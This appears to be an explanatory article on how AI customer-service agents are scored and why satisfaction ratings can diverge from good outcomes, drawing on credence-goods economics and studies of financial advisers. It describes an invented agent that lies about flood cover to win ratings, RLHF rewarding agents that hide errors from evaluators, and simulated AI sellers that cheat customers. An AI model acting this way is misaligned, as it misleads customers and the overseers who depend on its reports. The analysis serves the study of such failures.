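# When satisfied customers and good outcomes diverge for AI service agents

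## What is an AI service agent, and how is its work scored?

An AI service agent is an AI system that answers, advises or acts for a company's customers or patients. Most current agents run on a large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, which their builders connect to the company's records and to a small set of actions. An agent chooses its own next step, whereas an older scripted chatbot follows a path that a developer set in advance. The agent reads the customer's message, looks something up, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task, fails, or needs more information from the customer.

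Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million users, runs an AI service agent for a very common question, "Where is my card?" *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The agent fetches the tracking data, compares it with the expected delivery date, and asks questions that depend on the address, such as whether there is a concierge or a PO box. If the card still does not turn up, the agent offers a replacement and can order it without human help. It passes the conversation to a person when it cannot get the data it needs or has low confidence in its answer.

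A clinic's agent might ask follow-up questions of a patient who writes in about a fever and a rash, then advise the patient to wait, book an appointment or go to hospital. An insurer's agent might take a report of a burst pipe, check the policy, and tell the customer whether a claim is worth making. The Nubank customer will know within days whether the card came, but a policyholder who drops a valid claim on an agent's advice may never learn that it was valid.

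### How widely companies use them

The best adoption figures come from finance. Of the 352 financial firms surveyed for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 74% were at least piloting AI customer support, more than for any other customer-facing use. That 74% probably includes simpler tools as well as agents. The share was 82% among newer technology-based firms and 67% among established institutions. Across all purposes, 52% of the firms were using or piloting agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some independence, and more than half of those were still at the pilot stage.

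British figures are higher. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their fourth joint survey as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports that 86% of firms had adopted AI of some kind, up from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Among insurers, adoption had already reached 95% in the 2024 survey, according to Tech Monitor. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a *Financial Times* report that 80% of the surveyed firms had deployed agents and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, all reporting on their own use, and the 80% presumably includes agents that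 don't deal with customers.

Banks are nonetheless moving agents into customer-facing work. NatWest was testing them on complaints at the end of 2025, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). A year later, executives at BMO, a Canadian bank, promoted agentic card servicing alongside their quarterly earnings, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026). Sheldon Mills, who chaired the FCA's *The Mills Review*, expects retail finance to shift towards continuous services that customers delegate to AI. None of these surveys covers hospitals or clinics.

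### The usual scores

Companies score this work by asking the customer or by counting something in the conversation record. Five scores are common.

| Score | What it measures | Who supplies it, and when | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | How satisfied the customer was with the help, usually on a short scale | Customers who choose to reply, just after the chat | Whether the help was correct; the views of everyone who did not reply |
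| Likelihood to recommend | Whether the customer would recommend the service, usually from 0 to 10 | Customers who choose to reply, often just after the chat | Whether the help was correct; how far the answer reflects the company's wider reputation |
| Thumbs and emoji reactions | Approval or disapproval of a single answer | The customer, on reading it | The reason for the reaction; anything the customer learns later |
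| Resolution rate | Share of conversations that the agent settles without a person | The company's or vendor's software, after the customer confirms or goes quiet | Why the customer went quiet |
| Containment | Share of contacts that never reach a person | Chat and call records, when the contact ends | Whether the customer needed a person |

The standard form of the recommendation score is the Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of customers who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. If 60% answer 9 or 10 and 20% answer 6 or below, the score is 40. Answers of 7 and 8 count toward neither percentage. When companies ask the question right after a support conversation, they call the result a transactional Net Promoter Score. Nubank uses this version as its customer rating.

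Nubank also tracks the self-service rate, a measure similar to containment. It is the share of support needs that automated channels resolve without passing the customer to a person. Gupta and colleagues note that this rate usually trades off against satisfaction. A team can raise its ratings by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to human staff, which leaves the agent with the easy cases but lowers the self-service rate. Either number can therefore change substantially even when the agent's answers stay the same.

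Containment is also flawed because every transfer to a person lowers it, including the transfers that ought to happen. A patient with chest pain should reach a nurse, and a customer who is being defrauded should reach the fraud team. The grading rubric in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) therefore treats a correct transfer as a result in its own right, separate from success and failure, and does the same for correctly telling a customer that no solution exists. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) measured how many of a triage agent's transfers were right and how many of the cases that needed a transfer got one. Both figures were above 90%. It also compared automated scoring with human scoring, and the two agreed on 76% to 92% of objective judgements but only about 60% of subjective ones such as empathy and frustration, which presumably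 weigh heavily in a customer's rating.

### What vendors sell as an "outcome"

A customer's outcome is what happens to them as a result of the conversation, such as a card arriving, an insurer paying a claim or an infection clearing. Some software vendors use the same word for the event that triggers a charge. Intercom, which sells a support agent named Fin, charges businesses $0.99 for each "outcome" over chat or email. Intercom defines an outcome as Fin completing an action that the business configured it to perform.

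Usually that action is resolving a question, and a conversation can count as resolved in two ways. The customer may confirm that the answer helped, with a message such as "Ok thanks", or may leave without asking for more, which Intercom counts as an "assumed resolution". According to Fin's help pages, this happens after 24 hours of silence following the last reply. Under an older version of the terms, Intercom also counted a tap on a thumbs-up button as confirmation, so a reaction to one message could mark the whole conversation as resolved.

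A customer's silence is weak evidence that anything went well. According to Intercom's FAQ, the company charges even when a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves. It charges $1.99 for a phone call if the line drops for any reason after the caller has had at least one answer. Intercom doesn't charge when Fin detects frustration and hands over to human staff, or when the customer asks for a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. The cancellation doesn't seem to apply when a customer discovers a mistake months later and complains somewhere else.

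Intercom also charges for Fin's sales work. The price is $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospective buyer meets the client company's criteria and routes that person onward, for instance to a sales call, and $0.99 when Fin rules a prospect out. Intercom bills both as outcomes, and neither definition depends on whether the buyer needed the product. Such pricing sensibly spares a company from paying for conversations that Fin hands back unsolved, but it measures the vendor's work and very little of what happened to the customer.

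### Reporting, choosing and training

Managers read an agent's score in reports, product teams use it to decide which version of the agent to release, and developers can train a model to raise it.

A score in a report does not change the agent, so the only danger is that a manager draws the wrong conclusion from it. There is some reason to expect managers to rely on whatever number they have, because in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 55% of financial firms, and 76% of large institutions, found it hard to measure the value of their AI. Customers' reactions can still be informative. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas in which AI suggested replies to 138 human support staff. The staff's replies became faster and more empathetic. But when customers were complaining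 again about the same fault, such as a recurring delivery problem, their mood barely improved because they could see that the fault was still there.

A score matters more when a company uses it to choose between versions of an agent. Nubank did this with A/B tests, in which different live customers get different versions and the company compares the results. The team tried ten variants of the card agent, starting each on 1% of traffic and using automated checks to drop the unpromising ones. Ratings rose by as much as 37 percentage points over the original, and the self-service rate by 29. Gupta and colleagues also found that versions with fewer errors, as judged by checks built on expert analysts' labels, tended to get better ratings, which is evidence that satisfaction can follow quality. But the original could only search help pages or call in a person, while later versions could trace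 and replace a card, and almost any score would pick up a difference that large. Nubank's debt agent, which offers customers instalment plans for overdue loans, gained 40 points in the same way, but Gupta and colleagues report no measure of whether those customers got out of debt.

Before live customers use a service agent, many teams have one language model play the customer and another score the transcripts, then release the version with the higher score. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested this practice at Amazon on tasks whose success a program can largely check, such as airline and retail requests that should leave a database in a particular state. Three people, working blind, then rated 150 of the transcripts for satisfaction. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so a satisfied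 rating gave essentially no information about success. Among versions that the researchers had deliberately degraded, the raters gave their highest rating to a transcript that broke off halfway through the task.

An AI judge given the customer's goal and the agent's actions did much better. Only 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all the conversations it judged. But when two agents were nearly equal in real success, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, and teams usually compare near-equal candidates before a release. The raters in this study read simulated customers' chats and did not experience the results themselves, and the researchers chose the sample to cover a range of cases, so 57% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents fail. A correct database entry also does not guarantee a good outcome, since an agent can correctly process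 a cancellation for a customer who would have been better off keeping the policy.

Training on a score goes further, because it changes the model itself. People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers collect answers that people have scored or compared and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. Given a question and an answer, the reward model returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. The developers then have the main model write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the main model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the people who supplied the judgements liked a confident tone, confident answers will score well whether or not they are right.

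Those people may be paid raters or ordinary users, as when Meta trained a model on users' emoji reactions. Nubank had not yet used the customer rating as a training signal, which is a number that a model is trained to raise. Gupta and colleagues list using their evaluation methods to shape training as future work.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. People then do whatever raises the number, including things that don't serve its original purpose.

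The pressure is lightest when a manager only reads the score. It grows when a team picks the best of ten versions, since a version that pleases customers without helping them can score highest. Bodhwani and colleagues make the same point about release tests, because teams don't just read the results but also tune their agents to pass. The pressure is heavier still in training, which repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever the reward model scores higher.

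## Why would a customer be pleased with a bad result?

Pushing an agent towards higher ratings does little harm if the customers who give high ratings are also the ones who end up better off. But a customer can give a high rating and still end up worse off, as in the invented case of a homeowner whose insurance excludes floods. Each year there is a 1% chance of a flood that would do £40,000 of damage, and flood cover costs £150 a year. The homeowner asks an AI service agent whether the house is protected.

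Agent A falsely tells the customer "you are covered", and the customer leaves relieved. Agent B sells a £600 bundle that includes flood cover and some extras worth £50 to this customer. Agent C explains the exclusion, which is unwelcome news, and sells only the flood cover.

| Agent | Average rating out of 5 | Customer pays per year | Expected yearly cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | nothing | 1% of £40,000 = £400 |
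| B | 4.6 | £600 | £600 − £50 = £550 |
| C | 3.9 | £150 | £150 |

From best to worst, the agents rank A, B, C by rating and C, A, B by expected cost. B ranks last on cost because its customers pay so much for their flood cover. A customer who would be ruined by a £40,000 loss might still sensibly prefer B to A, and should do so if avoiding the risk is worth more than £150 a year to them on top of the expected loss. Either way, C is the best of the three. A company that picks A over C for a thousand such customers gains 0.9 of a star, while its customers save £150,000 in premiums but face an expected £400,000 of uninsured damage.

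### Quality the customer cannot see

Economists sort goods by how buyers learn about their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, uses petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows. Clothes are a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying, and wine is an experience good, which the buyer can judge after drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni added the credence good, whose quality the buyer can't reliably judge even after using it. Their typical example was a repair.

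The customer doesn't know what they need. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a whole engine when the car needs only a small adjustment. The car runs, as it would have after the adjustment, and the owner can observe only whether the problem is gone. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this overtreatment. Undertreatment is a cheap fix when the customer needed an expensive one, and overcharging is billing for more than the expert supplied. Agent B overtreats, while Agent A undertreats because it sells nothing to a customer who needed something.

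Undertreatment is harder to notice in insurance than in a garage, where customers tend to find out because the car breaks down again. Customers discover a missing flood clause only when there is a flood, so after a year 99 of A's 100 customers have had exactly the experience that proper cover would have given them.

The kind of cheating that pays also depends on what the customer can check. If a car owner pays only when the car runs, a dishonest garage does the small repair and bills for the large one. If the owner asks to see the old parts, that no longer works, and the garage makes more money by replacing parts that were fine. Something similar probably holds for AI agents. A check that the agent issued the policy it charged for would catch overcharging but would pass agent B every time.

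Some experts take advantage of customers who can't judge the quality of their service. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews a field experiment in which an undercover patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The experiment didn't measure how pleased a real patient would have been, though it is hard to see how one would have known the treatment was unnecessary.

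### A forecast built from the agent's own words

The customer rates agent A minutes after the chat, but any flood would come months or years later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *RLHS* that, as far as they could tell, companies that train advice chatbots on customer feedback collect it immediately, before the customer learns whether the decision was a good one. The rating therefore depends partly on how the customer expects the decision to turn out.

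Customers forecast how their case will turn out based partly on what the agent has just told them, so an agent can raise its satisfaction score by making that forecast more optimistic without improving the result. Poor forecasts would otherwise mostly add noise to the score.

Liang and colleagues make this precise with two definitions. Utility is the sum of the benefits and costs that follow the chat, with later ones counting for somewhat less. Let s stand for the facts the customer can't observe, here whether the policy covers flood, and let u(s) be the utility the customer can expect if s is true, given what they do after the chat. In simplified notation:

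Foresight value = Σ b(s) × u(s), where b(s) is the probability the customer gives to s after the chat.

Hindsight value = Σ p(s) × u(s), where p(s) comes from a forecast that the chat cannot alter.

The customer's estimate and the true one differ only in the probabilities they use. Suppose the homeowner starts out thinking it equally likely that the policy covers flood and that it doesn't. Going without flood cover has an expected cost of £400 a year, so the homeowner forecasts a cost of £200. Agent A falsely says that flood is covered, which lowers the forecast to zero. Agent C explains that it isn't, which raises the forecast to £400, and the homeowner then buys flood cover, which lowers it to £150. By the homeowner's reckoning, A has improved matters by £200 and C by only £50, which would explain the ratings. But the policy excluded flood all along, so the true expected cost before either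 chat was £400. A left that cost unchanged, and C reduced it by £250.

An agent's advice should influence what the customer does next, but Liang and colleagues argue that it should not affect the estimate of how that action will turn out. When a language model makes the estimate, the developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the model's prompt. The model may still be wrong about floods, but the agent gains nothing by talking the customer into the same mistake. Liang and colleagues then trained shopping assistants on both kinds of feedback.

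### Work the customer does not watch

Customers also don't see an agent query databases, submit forms or get error messages back. They read only its summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards in that situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In their model, each run of the agent has a true value, G. The evaluator sees only part of the run, forms beliefs about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever run has the higher expected value under those beliefs. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if they were based on G, so it instead learns G_obs, which is how good the run looks to the evaluator. The evaluator has overestimated the run if G_obs is higher than G, and underestimated it if G_obs is lower.

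Lang and colleagues then compare the agent that performs best with the agent that RLHF would favour, in cases where the best agent would not get the highest score from evaluators and the favoured agent does not perform best. They prove that the favoured agent must have at least one of two faults relative to the best agent. The first, deceptive inflation, is that it leads evaluators to overestimate it more, which raises its score. The second, overjustification, is that it leads evaluators to underestimate it less but performs worse.

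Their examples come from software installation. An agent can redirect error messages away from the log the evaluator reads. Training favours hiding the errors if the evaluator takes an empty log as a good sign, but not if the evaluator is suspicious enough. However, when a successful installation normally leaves no message, an evaluator who distrusts an empty log trains the agent to print long logs that nobody wants. An insurer's agent might likewise leave out that a claim form failed to submit, or spend ten minutes listing every clause it checked.

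The theorem assumes unlimited feedback and training that finds the highest-scoring policy. It also assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, which excludes an agent that describes its own results. Lang and colleagues mention an AI asset manager that falsely assures a client of rising values, but only in passing. Agent A tells the same kind of lie, which the foresight definition covers better. The gap between G_obs and G would close for a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves, but few insurance customers come close to that.

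Lang and colleagues tested whether developers could correct for what evaluators miss by giving the training procedure an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs. The procedure found the best behaviour in three of four small simulated tests. In the fourth, a clean installation and one with suppressed messages looked identical to the evaluator, so the feedback could not distinguish them.

### Missing replies and neglected tasks

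Customers who don't answer the survey can distort its result. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers are pleased and 100 are not. If a fifth of the pleased customers and a twentieth of the others reply, the company receives 180 good scores and 5 bad ones, so 97% of its replies are favourable. If 60% of the displeased customers reply instead, the figure is 75%. Missing replies can therefore push the figure above or below the true 90%, and the company can't tell which from the replies alone. A customer whom agent A has misled counts as pleased in both cases, because the survey closes long before the flood.

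Rewarding the score can also draw effort away from work the score doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argue that many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results because incentive pay also directs workers' attention. Critics of paying teachers by test scores had argued that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. In the model, this happens when the two kinds of teaching compete for the same time.

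The argument is clearest for a home contractor. The customer can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects these entirely. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how they are divided. If the customer adds even a small bonus for punctuality, every hour spent on advice reduces the bonus and earns nothing, so the contractor puts all the hours into punctuality and the job becomes worthless. The best contract of this kind therefore has no bonus, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding the measurable task when doing one task well makes the other easier.

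The parallel isn't exact, because an AI agent has no working day to divide. But agent C faces a sharper conflict than a shortage of hours, because the same sentence that helps the customer lowers the rating. Satisfaction surveys have also changed which tasks are measured, so the score now reflects courtesy but mostly not whether the advice is sound.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure ones in another, with strong incentives only in the first. For a bank, that would mean using customer ratings to guide the agent that traces lost cards but not the one that advises on debt. Their model describes human workers, so applying it to AI agents is a stretch, but the arrangement is easy to try.

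### Why waiting a year barely helps

Surveying customers again later can leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose the insurer surveys agent A's customers after a year. One in a hundred has had a flood, discovered the exclusion and lowered their rating to 1 star, and the rest still give 4.8 on average. The new average is 0.99 × 4.8 + 0.01 × 1, or about 4.76, which keeps agent A in first place. At that rate, A would take six years to fall below B and 27 to fall below C, assuming that the ratings for B and C stayed the same and that customers without a flood never changed their minds.

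Part of the reason is that so few customers learn in a year that the result was bad. The rating scale also limits how far a score can fall. A £40,000 loss can take at most 3.8 stars off a customer's score, and a rude reply might take off nearly as many. Floods also tend to hit many homes at once, so in most years the follow-up survey might show no change.

A later survey is no use for agent B, because its customers never have reason to find out that the extras were worth £50, and the few who are flooded will be grateful for the bundle.

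A hindsight rating, which a customer gives after learning how the decision turned out, is a much weaker measure than hindsight value because it reflects only what happened to that customer. Hindsight value averages over everything that could have happened, so the 1% chance of ruin counts against agent A in every conversation, whether or not there is a flood. To account for that risk, an insurer would have to tell customers about the exclusion before asking for a score, or calculate the expected loss itself.

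### When ratings do work

Ratings are a good guide to service quality when customers can see that quality, see it soon and encounter it often. Nubank's card tracing comes close to meeting these conditions, and a customer who gets a wrong answer about opening hours finds out the same afternoon.

Ratings can even reflect quality that customers can't see. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023) describes how researchers took computers with a fault they had introduced to German repair shops and compared the bills with the shops' online ratings. Better-rated shops charged less for the same repair, even though reviewers had written mainly about friendliness and whether the repair worked, and little about price. Perhaps owners who treat customers well also bill honestly.

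This is the best evidence against a general distrust of ratings, but the pattern held only for reviews that Yelp classed as recommended. Among reviews Yelp considered less reliable, better ratings went with higher prices, which is roughly what Goodhart's law would predict if some shops had arranged their own positive reviews. An AI agent's ratings may all come from real customers, but its developers can adjust its friendliness without changing its honesty, so the link between friendliness and honesty among shopkeepers may not hold for AI agents.

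Repeated dealings don't guarantee honesty either. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which four sellers and four customers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each customer had a large or a small problem, and only the seller knew which. Customers learned their own payoff after every round, and in some markets they could recognise a seller who had treated them badly. Recognition had no consistent effect on welfare. Sellers kept trying to cheat unless the researchers instructed them to care about other players' payoffs, while customers chose largely on price, which they could see. These customers were AI models relying on private memory, so the result is weak evidence about people who read public reviews.

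Showing customers the seller's objective worked better. In experiments with human customers, Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, found that AI sellers earned more than human ones at the customers' expense. Human sellers could also delegate their decisions to an AI and choose its objective, such as maximising their own profit or the total gain to both sides. When customers could see that choice, they moved to sellers whose AI pursued the total gain, and the market became much more efficient. The improvement disappeared when the choice was hidden. Customers in the experiment could rely on the disclosure, but Erlei suggests that real markets may need some regulation before customers can trust a company's statement of its AI's aims.

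## Do satisfied clients get good financial and insurance advice?

Regulators and economists have studied human advisers by comparing clients' opinions of advice with experts' opinions of it. In one method, shadow shopping, real customers seek advice and experts grade it. This lets researchers assess a retirement plan without waiting thirty years to see whether it worked, but the grades depend on the experts' standards, and experts can be wrong.

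### Sixty-four retirement plans

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial advisers, ran one such test in 2011. Its *Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012) covers 64 pieces of advice from advisers at 36 licensed firms. A research company recruited people in their fifties and sixties who planned to seek retirement advice or had done so in the previous 15 months. According to InvestSMART's *Shadow shoppers put planners in firing line* (2012), ASIC didn't tell participants where to go or what to ask. The participants gave ASIC details of their circumstances and copies of the advice, and filled in a questionnaire after receiving it. Eleven also gave interviews.

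ASIC developed the grading benchmarks with a 12-person group of industry representatives, someone from the Financial Ombudsman Service and someone from ASIC's consumer panel. At least two ASIC analysts assessed each case, and disagreements went to a third analyst or to the expert group. ASIC graded advice "poor" if it broke the legal requirement that an adviser have a reasonable basis for a recommendation. "Adequate" advice had good elements but significant weaknesses in the strategy or the products. The category was broad, and some of the advice in it was close to poor.

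ASIC graded 2 of the 64 pieces of advice good (3%), 37 adequate (58%) and 25 poor (39%). InvestSMART reports that 86% of the clients called the advice good quality, 5% called it poor and about 81% trusted it "a lot". A later trade-press article, ifa's *Disclosure doesn’t stop poor advice outcomes, ASIC finds*, gives the same 86% and 81%. ASIC's own announcement of the study omits these percentages but confirms that participants rated their advisers and the advice highly even when the advice was poor.

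ifa compares the 86% of clients who called their advice good with the 3% of advice that ASIC graded good. That exaggerates the disagreement, because a client who calls advice good may mean only that it was adequate. A fairer comparison is between the 39% that ASIC graded poor and the 5% that clients rated poor.

The percentages also allow a rough estimate of how well a good rating predicted good advice. If all 64 clients answered, about 55 called the advice good and 9 did not. Even if all 9 had received poor advice, the other 16 of the 25 clients with poor advice called it good, which is 29% of the 55 good ratings. Since 39% of all 64 clients had poor advice, those who gave a good rating were at most ten percentage points less likely to have received poor advice than clients overall, and perhaps no less likely. A bad rating may have been more informative, since only about three clients gave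 one and all three could have been right.

These shares are imprecise because the study covered only 64 cases. If those were a random sample, the true share of poor advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 51%, and the share of good advice from 1% to 11%. The clients were also volunteers, and people willing to show a regulator their finances may not be typical. ASIC had announced the study in advance, which may have made some advisers more careful than usual. Still, the sample is large enough to show that many clients failed to recognise poor advice.

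ASIC graded the quality of the advice, not the client's results. As ASIC noted in *Future of Financial Advice* (2012), even good advice can end badly, because advisers can't control how investments perform. Reckless advice can also turn out well, which is a reason to judge advisers by their advice rather than by its results. But the grades are only as good as the benchmarks. In a study for the European Commission, mystery shoppers made 1,200 visits to advisers across 27 countries, and almost 60% of the advice was classed as unsuitable. The study counted recommendations to buy shares or mutual funds as too risky, a standard that many economists would reject.

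### What the clients were judging

The study had only two good plans, too few to test statistically whether good advice pleased clients less than poor advice. But Kell (2012), an ASIC commissioner, told an audience of advisers in *ASIC's financial adviser work for 2012–13* that some clients who received better advice had rated it lower than other clients rated poor advice. The better advisers had explained more clearly that some of their clients' goals were unrealistic, and that the clients needed to control their debt, save more and work for longer. Kell gave no figures, so this may describe only a few people, but it matches the case of agent C, whose customers marked it down for telling them about the flood exclusion.

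About 44% of the written advice in the study did not consider how long the client's money would last, and about a third contained no cash-flow projections, in some cases for valid reasons. An adviser who skips the projection does not have to tell a client that their money will run out too early.

Some clients were pleased because they had misunderstood the advice. InvestSMART describes one who had a substantial pension balance, did not need to take risks and wanted to reduce the risk in the portfolio. The adviser recommended a high-growth portfolio with most of the money in shares and property, and the client believed that the risk had fallen. In a satisfaction survey, the client would presumably have said that the adviser had done what they asked.

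Clients judged advice more by the adviser's confidence and friendliness than by its actual effect on their finances, according to ASIC's annual report for 2011–12. ASIC's later *Report 627*, which drew on an online survey, 34 interviews and four group discussions, found a similar pattern, as one would expect with a credence good. In a passage quoted in ifa's *Persistent barriers preventing access to advice*, ASIC wrote that many participants did not feel equipped to judge an adviser's expertise and relied heavily on what they could easily observe, such as interpersonal skills.

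General scepticism about the profession did not seem to make clients doubt the advice they received. In one Australian survey, 42% of respondents would not trust financial planners or accept their recommendations, and around two-thirds of investors did not believe that advisers act in the client's best interests. Yet about four in five of the shadow shoppers had a lot of trust in the advice they received. This must be partly because people who distrust advisers don't hire them. When ASIC released the study, Kell made the related point that people who thoroughly understand personal finance are less likely to need a planner. The people best able to judge the advice therefore seldom ask for it.

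### Advisers with something to sell

ASIC had already run a larger survey in 2005, on superannuation, Australia's system of retirement savings accounts. ASIC's *Survey finds quality of advice on super still needs improvement* reports on 306 pieces of advice from 259 advisers. According to Money Management's *Conducting shadow shop*, the survey company found 1,192 suitable people willing to take part, and 414 of them completed the survey. The company paid participants $200, and they chose their own advisers. Most (59%) went to an adviser or firm they already used.

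ASIC staff checked the advice against the law and found that 16% was not reasonable given the client's needs, and a further 3% probably was not. Where advisers told clients to switch funds, a third of the advice lacked credible reasons and risked leaving the client worse off. ASIC also found that clients could rarely detect bad advice.

The other 81% passed the legal test, and ASIC thought the broader advice, on matters such as how much to contribute, was generally helpful. A satisfied client in this survey had therefore most likely received lawful advice, but mainly because most clients had. The share of advice found unreasonable in 2005 was about half the share ASIC graded poor in 2011, but the two studies covered different kinds of advice, so the difference does not show that advisers got worse.

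Unreasonable advice was three to six times more common when the adviser had a conflict of interest. The conflict was usually that the adviser would earn more if the client followed the recommendation, or that the product belonged to a company associated with the adviser's firm. ASIC did not assign the conflicts at random, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the advisers. For example, less competent advisers might have been more likely to join firms that paid by commission.

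Such conflicts were normal in 2011. In 78% of the retirement cases, the adviser earned a commission or a percentage of the money invested. Three-quarters of the 57 recommendations to buy a new or replacement product were for in-house products. An estimated 85% of Australian advisers had ties to a company that issued financial products, and the vast majority of the rest took commissions from such companies.

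Satisfaction ratings may not be to blame for this bad advice, because most of these advisers earned money from what the client bought, whatever the client thought of the conversation. Bad advice could have been common even if no adviser had cared about pleasing the client. Separating the desire to please from the desire to sell requires controlling both what the client wants and what the client needs, which shadow shopping with real customers can't do.

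### Do advisers correct a client's mistakes?

For the audit study *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to financial advisers in the United States. The auditors posed as clients with different needs and beliefs, and they presented several kinds of investment portfolio. One kind reflected return chasing, or buying whatever has recently gone up, a mistake that tends to be profitable for advisers. Others went against the adviser's financial interests, such as a diversified portfolio of index funds with very low fees.

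The advisers failed to correct clients' mistakes, and often reinforced those that made money for the adviser. They encouraged clients to chase returns, which an adviser might do either to please the client or to earn more. But they also pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, on clients who already held cheap, well-diversified index funds. That is hard to explain as flattery, because an adviser who only wanted to please would have praised the index funds and left them alone.

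Experiments in India tested the two motives more directly. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) sent auditors to life insurance agents who sold two main kinds of policy. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance, which the researchers grouped with similar endowment policies, combines life cover with savings and has a much higher premium.

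For most purposes, term insurance was the far better buy. One ten-year savings policy from a private insurer, ICICI Pru, cost Rs 15,140 a year, or Rs 151,400 in total. It paid a little over Rs 200,000 if the customer died, and otherwise Rs 137,782 at the end, which was less than the customer had paid in. For the same money, a customer could buy term cover worth Rs 2,050,000, put the rest into government savings certificates at 8% interest, and finish with Rs 169,942. Agents still often dismissed term insurance, saying its premiums would be "wasted" if the customer lived.

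Whole life insurance can make sense for a customer who lacks the discipline to save, because ending the policy early is expensive. In the pilot visits, the auditors ruled out this reason by telling agents that they wanted risk cover and preferred to save in a bank. The agents recommended term insurance in only 9% of those visits.

The main experiment varied the customer's need and belief independently. Half the auditors said they feared dying early and wanted affordable cover, so term insurance suited them. The others said they wanted to save but lacked the discipline, which made whole life at least defensible. Each auditor also said they had heard that one of the two products might be good for them, which either matched or contradicted their stated need.

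Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation when customers stated a need for it, and 10 points more likely when customers merely believed it was a good product, whether or not that belief was correct. Agents therefore responded about as strongly to what customers had heard as to what they needed. They mostly responded by adding term insurance to a whole life policy. Agents recommended term alone to 5% of the customers for whom it was the right product, and whole life alone to 74%.

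Agents might sensibly have followed a customer's belief because they took it as a clue to an unstated need. Anagol and colleagues reply that agents would then have given the belief less weight when it contradicted the stated need, but they found no sign that agents did. The reply is reasonable, though failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

### Pleasing the client or earning the commission

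One hypothetical adviser always agrees with the client, and another always sells the policy that pays the adviser more. The Indian experiment covers four situations in which we can compare their recommendations.

| Client needs | Client believes in | Adviser who agrees recommends | Adviser after commission recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Term | Term (right) | Whole life (wrong) |
| Term | Whole life | Whole life (wrong) | Whole life (wrong) |
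| Whole life | Term | Term (wrong) | Whole life (right) |
| Whole life | Whole life | Whole life (right) | Whole life (right) |

The real agents were a mixture of the two, but much closer to the one seeking commission. When a client needed whole life insurance but believed term was the better choice, whole life also paid a higher commission, so correcting the client could have earned the agent more. Agents were still more likely to recommend term when the client believed in it. Anagol and colleagues suggest that contradicting a customer risks losing the sale, and with it the whole commission.

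Rough arithmetic shows why agents still recommended whole life so often. One insurer's policies paid agents up to 35% of the first year's premium on whole life and 25% on term. Applied to the ICICI Pru premiums, those rates give Rs 5,299 for selling the savings policy and Rs 852 for selling the term policy. An agent who sees a 60% chance of selling the term policy would still expect to earn more by pushing the savings policy, unless the chance of selling it was below about 10%. This calculation is only illustrative because the rates and premiums come from different companies. Agents also seemed to base their recommendations on what the customer could pay. They suggested premiums of about Rs 31,000 for term and Rs 28,000 for whole life to auditors who presented the same income and family, although the term policies offered more than four times the cover.

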